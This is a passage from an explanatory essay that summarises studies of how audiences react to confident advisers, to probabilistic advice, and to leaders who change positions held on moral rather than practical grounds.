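But audiences may care less about certainty than experts suppose. In eleven experiments reported in Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons's *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), participants preferred advisers who sounded confident, but they did not rate advice lower for containing a probability or a range of outcomes. An adviser who firmly says "there is a 70% chance", roughly as superforecasters do, can apparently express uncertainty and still benefit from sounding confident.

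Changing one's mind in public can make a person seem less confident. Leslie John and colleagues (2019), in *The Self-Presentational Consequences of Upholding One's Stance in Spite of the Evidence*, studied entrepreneurs at a pitch competition. Most refused to back down when challenged, even though those who backed down impressed investors more. In the team's experiments, people who changed their minds in response to evidence seemed more intelligent but less confident, so the effect on an audience may depend on which quality it values.

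The penalty is clearer when the original position was a moral one. *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (2017), by Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt, reports fifteen studies of how people judge leaders who change their views. Participants saw leaders who dropped a position they had defended on moral grounds as more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than leaders who dropped one they had defended on practical grounds. This was true even of participants who agreed with the new position. A politician who presents a policy as a matter of principle, when it really depends on a forecast, will therefore face harsher judgment for following the evidence later.
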